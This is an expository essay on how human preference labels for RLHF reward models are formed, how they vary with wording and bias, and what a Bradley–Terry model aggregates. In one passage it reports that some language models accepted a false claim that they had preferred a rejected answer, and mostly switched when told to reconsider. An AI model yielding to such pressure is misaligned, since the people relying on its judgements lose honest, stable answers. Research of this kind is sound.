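Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, allow preferences to change, and look for something more stable underneath. They suggest that at any one time, only some properties of the options motivate a person. After an attack of gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Dietrich and List call the set of properties that currently motivate a person the *motivational state*, M. Each person also has a *weighing relation*, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. The person's preferences are *property-based* if one weighing relation gives the right ranking in every motivational state. Formally, for any options x and y and any possible state M,

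x ≽_M y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

The left side means that in state M the person likes x at least as much as y. Applying the rule means listing the properties of each option that currently motivate the person and comparing the two lists.

Take two properties, B for "brief" and E for "explains the fault". The short answer has B and the long one has E. Suppose Ruth and Owen share this weighing relation:

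{B, E} > {E} > {B} > ∅.

If both properties motivate Owen, he compares {E} with {B} and picks the long answer. If only brevity motivates Ruth, she compares {B} with the empty set and picks the short one. So they can disagree even if they weigh everything the same way. But Ruth would make the same choice if both properties motivated her and she ranked {B} above {E}. To tell these cases apart, we could ask her how well each answer explains the fault before she chooses, which may get her to care about the explanation. She should then switch to the long answer if she shares Owen's weighing relation, but not if she ranks brevity higher.

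In a starker example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both players rank outcomes by adding up the payoffs that motivate them. A player motivated only by their own payoff will defect whatever the other does, because that gets them 3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0. A player motivated by both payoffs will cooperate whatever the other does, because that makes the total 4 instead of 3, or 3 instead of 2. The two players act in opposite ways even though they have the same weighing relation.

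Dietrich and List think such changes are not always just changes in belief. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol may refuse to enter a bar because he expects that the appeal of wine would reverse his preference once he was inside, even though he wouldn't learn anything new about wine there. His preference could also change back when he left and change again on his next visit. Learning can't easily explain this, because people don't normally unlearn a fact when they leave a place.

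Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences are property-based exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property starts to motivate the person, their preference between two options that both lack it does not change. The proof assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing only their shared properties is possible too.

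Dietrich and List argue that this theory becomes testable once somebody adds a hypothesis about which states are possible, which situations produce them, or how the person weighs properties. Without such a hypothesis, the theory could fit almost any choice, because anyone can explain a surprising one by saying that different properties must have motivated it. If at most three properties can motivate someone at once, for instance, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations, so a person who ranks nine options without ties refutes the hypothesis. This test is easy to pass, and a single choice between two answers to a question about a tap can't refute the hypothesis.

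The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a more specific objection in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property motivating, so their theory could just as well attribute the choice to the colour of the cup. Similarly, when the longer answer is also the more accurate one, a preference model could attribute the choice to either property. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would normally show whether taste or colour mattered, but if motivational states depend on the situation, the new cup may also change the person's state. The test therefore works only if the experimenter can assume that the state stayed the same, or can measure what the person was attending to.

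### Wanting what is available

In both of these theories, the available options can affect what people choose, but the stable tastes or weights behind those choices do not come from the options. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, describes preferences that do come from the options. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when people have unintentionally adjusted what they want to what they can get. Adaptive preferences are awkward for utilitarians, who judge an outcome by how far it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them, yet by the utilitarian standard, keeping them from it seems to do it no harm.

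Suppose Ruth's old chatbot gave only short answers, and over the years she came to regard long ones as waffle. Her new chatbot offers both, and she picks the short answer. Her choice is a reasonable guide to what other users of the old chatbot will pick, but a worse guide to what people who have always had both kinds will pick. It may not predict Ruth's own choices after six months with the new chatbot. If developers trained the next model on choices like hers, they might make its answers shorter, preserving the limit that produced her preference.

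One way to tell adaptation from learning is to see whether a new preference reverses when the person returns to their old circumstances. Elster discusses a farm labourer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city, and comes to prefer the city. Moving back to the farm will undo the new preference if the labourer has merely got used to the city, but won't by itself undo it if the labourer has learned what city life is like. Elster admits that this test is imperfect, because some preferences that come from addiction are also irreversible.

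Adaptation can also look like a difference in beliefs. Researchers found that American soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that soldiers come to expect too much where many people move up. Elster suggests that adaptation could also explain the frustration, with soldiers losing the desire for promotion where it is rare and regaining it where it is common. The complaints fit both explanations, but the army could help distinguish them by giving everyone an accurate estimate of their chances. That should reduce frustration if Merton is right, but may do little if soldiers in services with more promotion want it more.

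Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster can't clearly separate adaptation from *character planning*, where people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Elster thinks adaptation undermines autonomy and character planning doesn't. He describes adaptation as a causal process, but deliberate change has causes too. He also describes it as unconscious, but so is the process that makes people hungry, and nobody thinks hunger makes the wish for dinner less autonomous. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences have an explanation that must stay hidden from the person who holds them. The fox in the fable could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if it knew it thought so only because they were out of reach.

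This dispute matters more for deciding whether to act on Ruth's choices than for predicting them. If she deliberately trained herself to like short answers because she wanted to spend less time online, a developer has good reason to give her short answers. If she only got used to them, the developer has less reason to do so. Her choice gets the same label either way, and on Colburn's account even Ruth may be unable to tell which happened.

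### Three descriptions of the same behaviour

All of the tests so far require more observations of Ruth, with a dry floor, with a blue cup, and after six months with a new chatbot. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even every possible observation of this kind would not be enough to separate what a person wants from how they decide. They assume that an observer already knows the person's *policy*, which is what that person would do in every situation, and wants to divide it into a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy and represents how the person decides, including all biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) equals the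 policy.

Suppose Ruth picks the short answer when her floor is wet and the long answer when it is dry. The following three descriptions all fit her choices.

| Description of Ruth | Wet floor: short | Wet floor: long | Dry floor: short | Dry floor: long | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
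| Follows a fixed rule, with zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Short if wet, long if dry |

The rational Ruth gets what she wants each time. The anti-rational Ruth wants the opposite but always chooses what she wants least, so she makes the same choices, because picking the lowest value of −R is the same as picking the highest value of R. The third Ruth doesn't want anything and just follows the rule. We can't tell the three apart by observing their choices in either situation.

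Any reward function, even one that favors answers containing the letter q, fits Ruth's policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it has important consequences, at least for an assistant that knows only Ruth's policy. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

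All three descriptions predict Ruth's choices correctly every time, so a developer who only wants to predict her can use any of them. But to help her or to predict somebody else, the developer needs to know which one is true. When the floor is wet, Ruth should get the short answer if she is rational and the long one if she is anti-rational. If she has no goals, it makes no difference which she gets. Now suppose the developer learns that Owen has the same goals as Ruth and always picks what he wants most. If Ruth is rational, Owen will choose as she does. If she is anti-rational, he will do the opposite. If she has no goals, her choices give no basis for predicting his.

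The Bradley–Terry formula avoids the problem by assuming a planner. A slightly more general version makes this visible:

P(a over b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))).

The number β describes how strongly a person's choices follow the scores, and the usual formula sets it to 1. If a then scores 1 point higher than b, the person has about a 73% chance of picking a. The chance is the same if a scores 1 point lower and β = −1, which describes someone who likes b more but tends to pick a. It is also the same if a scores 2 points higher and β = 0.5, which describes someone who cares twice as much but chooses less carefully. All three explanations fit ordinary preference data equally well.

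### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't exclude the theory that Ruth is anti-rational, even though it looks contrived. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

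Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's whole policy takes a million bits. No planner and reward function that fit Ruth can take many fewer, because a short instruction to apply one to the other turns them into a program for the policy. The description of Ruth as following a fixed rule consists of the policy plus a statement that every reward is zero, which might add a hundred bits. The description of the rational Ruth in the table is nearly as short. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. Both are therefore close to the shortest description possible. Reversing any description takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. Even if an observer found the true description of Ruth, an opposite one of about the same length would fit equally well.

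Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true description is probably longer than these, because it would have to specify which of Ruth's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They mention the students whose social security numbers affected how much they offered for wine and chocolates. The description has to include the size of this effect for each product and each person, and the policy doesn't show how much of a student's offer was a mistake. People's judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so any particular set of judgements adds further information to the description.

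This last step is less secure than the others because Armstrong and Mindermann support it only with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. They do prove that the odd descriptions are close to the shortest, but the proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true description of Ruth has the shortest code, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign have short programs.

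### Objections, and what else would help

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss several ways to make simplicity work as a criterion. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length. But following a fixed rule takes no longer than the policy itself, so this description is still among the simplest. Another is to limit the complexity of only the reward function, or only the planner. That fails because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as a reward function can be, and "pick the highest" is one of the simplest planners. A third is to require the two parts to be about equally complex. This excludes all three versions of Ruth in the table, but not a mixed version who follows a fixed rule when her floor is wet and is rational when it is dry. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most proposals of this third kind seem to come from a wish to escape the result, not from a principled view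 of how people decide.

A stronger objection is that people solve this problem all the time. Ruth's friends know that she doesn't want water on her floor, and they would agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*. On this view, the result is more a reason to state the assumptions openly than to despair.

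Fairly weak assumptions would rule out some explanations of Ruth's choices. If people usually pick what they want in easy cases, where they know the facts and have time to think, we can exclude the anti-rational Ruth. If they also want *something* in those cases, we can exclude the Ruth with no goals. These assumptions don't settle harder cases, such as how much of Owen's liking for long answers is pleasure in learning and how much is a mistaken habit of trusting length. A developer could try to estimate the habit from questions where everyone wants the same thing, such as a correct date, and then correct for it on other questions. But that requires also assuming that Owen makes the same kind of mistake on both kinds of question.

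Information about how people reach a decision can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob bets as if he has that pair, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will. She makes the same call in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, anyone who could read the code would see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would have to know what the variables stand for, and working out the equivalent for a human brain is much harder.

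Asking Ruth for her reasons helps only if the developer also assumes that she is honest and knows her own reasons. Her answer is itself behaviour, and a fixed rule could produce the words "I wanted to stop the leak" as easily as it produces a click. Colburn denies that people know their own reasons when their preferences are adaptive.

Experiments can separate the four causes better than this result might suggest, because beliefs, circumstances and some habits can be changed one at a time. A developer could swap the positions of the two answers, tell Ruth and Owen that the answers are equally reliable, ask them to imagine the same wet floor, and teach Ruth some plumbing. If Owen still picks the long answer and Ruth the short one, position, trust in length, urgency and skill are unlikely to be the reason. Ruth and Owen then probably have different tastes, but this conclusion assumes that what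 they each keep choosing is what they want.

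## How much of a preference label comes from the way it was collected?

Developers usually ask each person about a pair of answers only once, so they can rarely tell whether that person would keep making the same choice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two datasets in which the same people had scored very similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as did 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

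Both figures include people who had good reason to give different scores. In PRISM, the researchers matched similar prompts, but the answers to them could differ, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. Someone who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is doing the task as intended. An appendix lists the PRISM rate as 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, with no explanation for the difference. PluriHarms contained only seven pairs of similar requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues expected one request to score higher. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, while the other asked what personal details it keeps. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, people gave the higher score to the request that the researchers expected to score higher. Without these cases, the rate for PluriHarms is about 20%.

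The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that both requests in a pair were for the same kind of thing, worded differently. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
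|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Large changes were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app they mostly cancelled out, so a developer who averaged enough people would get nearly the same result from either wording. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and asking more people would not remove that difference. But a single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent, and the two reactor requests may not quite be. The first is about raising reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The second is about maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering, though it also involves suppressing the automatic shutdown.

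### Four explanations for an unstable score

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person scored the same answer from the same model twice, and the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types, each with its own remedy.

The researchers classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, where the person had no preference to report. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers would drop such scores or give them less weight. They classed another 14 cases (32%) as constructed preferences. In one, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The remedy for constructed preferences is to ask a better question and treat the scores with caution.

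Four cases (9%) were measurement artifacts, where something had gone wrong with the task. In one, the model had only repeated the user's question, and the same person scored this 1 one time and 47 another, probably without reading it properly when they gave the 47. Developers can fix the task or screen the annotators. The last case was a genuine preference that hadn't settled. Someone gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection can't be good. Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences.

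These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose cases with inconsistent scores and don't report how many people scored a repeated answer consistently. The type they assigned to a case also depends heavily on its content. When someone's score for a greeting jumped, they called it a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain it. A similar jump on a political question would count as a constructed preference, because such a question gives people several things to consider. They classed all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. This result mostly follows from how they defined the types, although they take it as support for them.

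They also argue that unstable answers are common on the value judgements that matter most for AI. The 44 cases offer little support for this, since all 25 non-attitudes concerned generic exchanges or factual questions, and only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. If people don't care how a chatbot greets them, a reward model that gets greetings slightly wrong does little harm. People may even have scored the greetings sincerely, if they judged each one against other answers they had just seen. The effect of rewording in PluriHarms is better evidence about values, but it rests on three pairs of requests. A follow-up survey of 15 people found a clear effect for one of two reworded pairs.

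### Removing the less consistent half

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They measured consistency without using repeated items. They sorted the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 0 means that someone scores all requests on a theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means that their scores vary as much within a theme as in a random set.

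Filtering by this ratio can remove careful readers. Suppose there are two requests about weapons and two about privacy, with one dangerous and one harmless request on each theme. Someone who judges by theme might give both weapons requests 90 and both privacy requests 10, for a ratio of 0. Someone who reads each request might give the dangerous ones 90 and the harmless ones 10. Their scores differ more between requests on the same theme than between requests paired at random, so their ratio is 1.5. The filter would remove this second person, even though they might give exactly the same scores next week.

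The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. So the filter separates two groups who judge differently, but it doesn't show which group's preferences are more genuine. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, 17 verdicts changed when they kept only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent half. But the verdicts came from samples of only five people, with any score above 50 counting as harmful, so some close verdicts would change just because different people were sampled. Ghafouri and colleagues don't compare their filter with removing a random half.

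Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted a person's ratio, so developers couldn't easily use them to screen people in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### People who read the question differently

Repeating a question won't reveal that two people understand it differently. Suppose a developer asks Ruth and Owen which answer about the dripping tap is more helpful. Ruth takes "helpful" to mean that she can act on the answer at once, and Owen takes it to mean informative. Each makes the same choice every time, so both pass a test of each person's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also use "helpful" as their example, and add that a third person might take it to mean emotionally supportive. In psychological measurement, a question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the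 same thing in the same way in every group.

The developer could give Ruth and Owen different answers if they want different things, but should change the question if they only read "helpful" differently. For example, they might agree if asked which answer would get the tap fixed sooner. A model fitted to people who read "helpful" as Ruth does could predict Owen's labels badly even if everyone wanted the same thing from a chatbot.

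Researchers can test for this problem by comparing people from two groups who give similar scores on related questions, to see whether they still differ on a particular one. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning* analysis. If both groups agree on which answers are accurate, clear and quick to use, but not on which are helpful, they may be using the word "helpful" differently. Or they may mean the same thing by it but weigh those qualities differently, so it helps to interview annotators about how they reach their judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both methods but didn't apply either to PRISM or PluriHarms, so we don't know how much of the disagreement in those datasets comes from people understanding the terms differently.

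A preference label can depend partly on the instructions people receive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes *Community Alignment*, a dataset that contains choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They were instructed to follow their own opinion rather than an outside rubric, although rubrics are common in such work. The same person could reasonably give different labels under the two kinds of instruction.

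In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable procedure for each. For example, a developer could ask annotators about accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of helpfulness. These questions are easier to understand, but someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. If the developer decides, the final score reflects the developer's preferences as well as the annotators'.

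### When annotators miss a switched answer

In one experiment, people often didn't object when the answer they had chosen was replaced with the one they had rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a reason. On four of these pages per worker, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or didn't mention the other 91%. Thirty-nine workers objected to none of their four swaps.

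One worker chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that how people are asked shapes their preferences in ways they can't detect. But each swap came after the choice. To notice it, workers had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, with only one still on the screen, and trust their memory over what the screen showed. Someone can choose between two hotel rooms for good reasons and still not notice if the confirmation shows a photo of the other one.

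The workers' reasons suggest that many choices left some trace. In 34.5% of swaps, the reason fitted the answer the worker originally chose, not the one on the screen. For example, one worker liked the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original answer contained. In 21% of swaps the reason fitted the answer on the screen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell.

A better test would show workers the same pairs again a week later. If those who had missed a swap mostly repeated their original choice, they probably had a preference and had just forgotten what they picked. If they chose each answer about equally often, the first choice probably meant little. And if they now favoured the answer the page had attributed to them, the swap had changed their preference. Wu didn't run this test, but cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced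 their later choices. That influence is better evidence of constructed preferences than a missed swap is.

Many of Wu's pairs were probably hard to choose between, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If every pair had the same gap in scores, that rate would imply a gap of about 0.7, while the usual rate of agreement between annotators would imply 1.2. The 91% figure is not the share of labels that are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the choice is recorded before anyone could ask about it.

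### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much damage wrong labels would do, by reversing a random share of the labels in 160,800 human comparisons from Anthropic and fitting reward models to the result. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on new pairs, and with 30% it lost 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice the wrong labels.

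The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose 73% of labels favour option *a*. Reversing 30% of the labels at random leaves 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 59%, favouring *a*. The best-fitting gap between the two scores falls from 1 to 0.37, but *a* still scores higher. With enough data, random reversals shrink the gaps without changing the order, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Wu found that the average gap halved with about 16% of labels wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

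A reward model can recover much of the right order even from labels with many random mistakes. Mistakes on close pairs did more harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model changed its preferred answer on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Noisier labels also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Because Wu reversed the labels artificially, these results show what wrong labels would do, but not how many labels are wrong in practice.

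Language models that replace the workers have a similar problem. Wu told fifteen older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu told the models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched to it 91% of the time.

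### The same goal, different choices

Researchers had noticed earlier that the form of a question affects judgements of chatbot answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores with direct choices between answers. If someone scores one answer 6 and another 4 but picks the second when asked to choose, the two kinds of feedback conflict, much as the gamblers' prices conflicted with their choices. Two equal scores followed by a choice also count as a conflict, even if the scale was too coarse to show a small difference. We can't tell from a conflict which kind of feedback is closer to what the person wants.

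In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by teaching everyone the same goal. In their game, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 when it reaches its destination. People compared two short paths and could judge them by the points earned so far or by how good the vehicle's decisions were.

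Suppose the destination is eight moves away. After three moves, one path has collected a coin and has −2 points, but is nine moves from the destination. The other has gone straight towards the destination and has −3 points, but is only five moves away. The first path has more points so far but can finish with at most 39, while the second can finish with 42. Two people who both want the highest final total could choose different paths if one of them thinks the question is about points so far.

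In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the researchers showed people either each path's points so far or the points it had wasted, but didn't tell them to use these figures. In other experiments, they trained people to follow one of the two rules, or changed the question. The table gives the share of choices that fitted each rule, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

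| What the researchers changed | Choices that fitted points so far | Choices that fitted decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| Information on display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, followed by a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Changing "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices by about 10 points. Asking which path reflects better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because most people already judged the paths that way. These figures are rough because the experiments after the first had only nine or ten people in each group. In the wording experiment, the researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

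Training people to judge by the points already scored carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, but training them to judge by decision quality didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the decision-quality rule, which was harder, tired people out. Those who learned it found it harder to focus, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The control group also started higher, which left less room for improvement.

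People followed the training even when they didn't fully accept the rule. In the new game, 86% of the choices made by people trained to judge by the points scored so far fitted that rule, though they rated how often they agreed with it at 4.8 out of 7. The training also changed the final question to name the figure to use, so these choices partly measure obedience to an instruction.

The two rules hardly differ for a single chatbot answer, so the percentages don't transfer directly to chatbot training. But chatbot annotators may also report something other than which answer they like better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

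### Would more labels or better noise models be enough?

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, and a richer model can reduce their effect by allowing for unreliable annotators. But neither method can remove a bias that pushes every label in the same direction.

Suppose answer a's true score is 1 point higher than b's, but people favour the answer on the right as if it had an extra 0.5 points. If a is always on the right, about σ(1.5), or 82%, of people will choose it, however many labels the developer collects. A model can't separate the position effect from the true gap, because a true gap of 1.5 with no position effect fits the labels equally well. If the developer instead puts a on the right half the time, a will win about 82% of comparisons on the right and σ(0.5), or 62%, on the left. The model can then estimate the position effect and recover the true gap of 1.

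Developers can also vary the wording and measure how much difference it makes. We know that position shouldn't matter, but developers can't calculate whether "prefer" or "better immediate outcomes" is the right question. They have to decide what the labels are supposed to measure.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models exist, but argue that their four types of response need different treatment. This seems too strong for non-attitudes. Someone who picks at random has β = 0 in the general version of the Bradley–Terry formula, so a model that estimates β for each annotator will give no weight to that person's labels, which amounts to excluding them. Noise models are less useful when people read "helpful" differently, since each of them may look reliable. And if people judge each pair only once, someone with unusual tastes may look like someone who answers at random, because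 both often disagree with the majority. Repeating some questions would help, since the person with unusual tastes will usually give the same answer again.

Asking people to judge some items twice is fairly cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five people each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, adds $250. The repeats can show who answers almost at random, but not why other people change their answers. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers suggest writing a second version of 10% to 15% of the items and showing the two versions to different people. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

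*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements as they read a prompt and two answers. Annotators reread an answer in about half of the trials but rarely went back to the prompt. They agreed with each other more when they reread, and less when they took a long time, possibly because the choice was close.

Extra labels are most useful for close calls. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares judgements of the same content as text and as audio. One person's rating matched the panel's winner on 76% to 78% of prompts where AI ratings of the answers were furthest apart, but on only 49% to 52% where they were closest. Liu and colleagues describe methods for choosing which comparisons to collect, and from whom, so that each label adds as much information as possible about the scores. These methods save money, but they don't show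 whether the question was a good one. For audio, *Same Words, Different Judgments* recommends balancing the order of the clips and collecting ratings on a continuous scale, because people hear the clips one after another and researchers can't correct either-or labels afterwards for the influence of the most recent clip.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF should meet stricter transparency standards because it is both a survey and a form of content moderation. They read OpenAI's technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and conclude that these disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well a system serves people with different values. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods behind it. If outsiders don't know what the annotators were asked, they can't check whether a 60% majority in such data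 would hold if the question were different.

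## What does one model learn from people who want different things?

Even if all annotators understand the question and consider it carefully, some will prefer one answer and some the other. A standard reward model still gives each answer a single score, so fitting it combines their preferences much as an election combines votes. The loss function determines how they are combined.

### Hidden context

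*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the model. In its example, a company runs a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer answers about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most customers slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. The reward model can't treat the two groups differently, because income isn't one of its inputs.

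Formally, a person's utility u(a, z) depends on the answer a and on the hidden context z, such as the family's income. The share of people who choose a over b is

p(a, b) = E_z[O(a, b, z)],

where O is 1 if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if they are equal. E_z means the average over the people who gave the labels. The model can learn p(a, b), but not which people chose a.

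The definition of hidden context is very broad. It covers the standard an annotator was told to apply, Ruth's wet floor, a lapse of attention, and the date, if people want different things at different times of year.

### The model ranks answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer:

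B(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all other answers b.

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a tiny change in any one score must leave the loss unchanged. For the score of a, this happens when the wins that the model predicts for a add up to its actual wins:

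Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

The model may therefore be wrong about particular pairs, but each answer's average predicted win rate equals its Borda count. If answer a has a higher score than answer b, the model predicts that a is more likely than b to beat any third answer, and that a is more likely than not to beat b. So a has the higher average predicted win rate, and therefore the higher Borda count.

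Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a version of the theorem for data in which some answers come up more often than others, so the average gives more weight to more frequent opponents. They trace the central equation to work on tournaments that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929, before Bradley and Terry.

Real reward models don't fully meet the third assumption, since one set of parameters produces all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a model whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features can't reproduce Borda count in general. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that such a model can even rank answer A below answer B when every annotator prefers A, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. Borda count is therefore the standard method's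 target, which a real model may miss.

### When many weak preferences outvote a few strong ones

Suppose that 80% of the college chatbot's customers get 1 more unit of utility from an answer that leaves out the grant, and the other 20% get 10 more units from one that mentions it. With only two answers, Borda count ranks them by their share of votes, so the answer that leaves out the grant wins. The best-fitting gap in scores is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. But mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit, at 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 units compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for leaving it out.

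More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. If the 20% had only a 1-unit preference for hearing about the grant, everyone would make the same choices, but leaving it out would be better on average (0.8 against 0.2). Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such labels.

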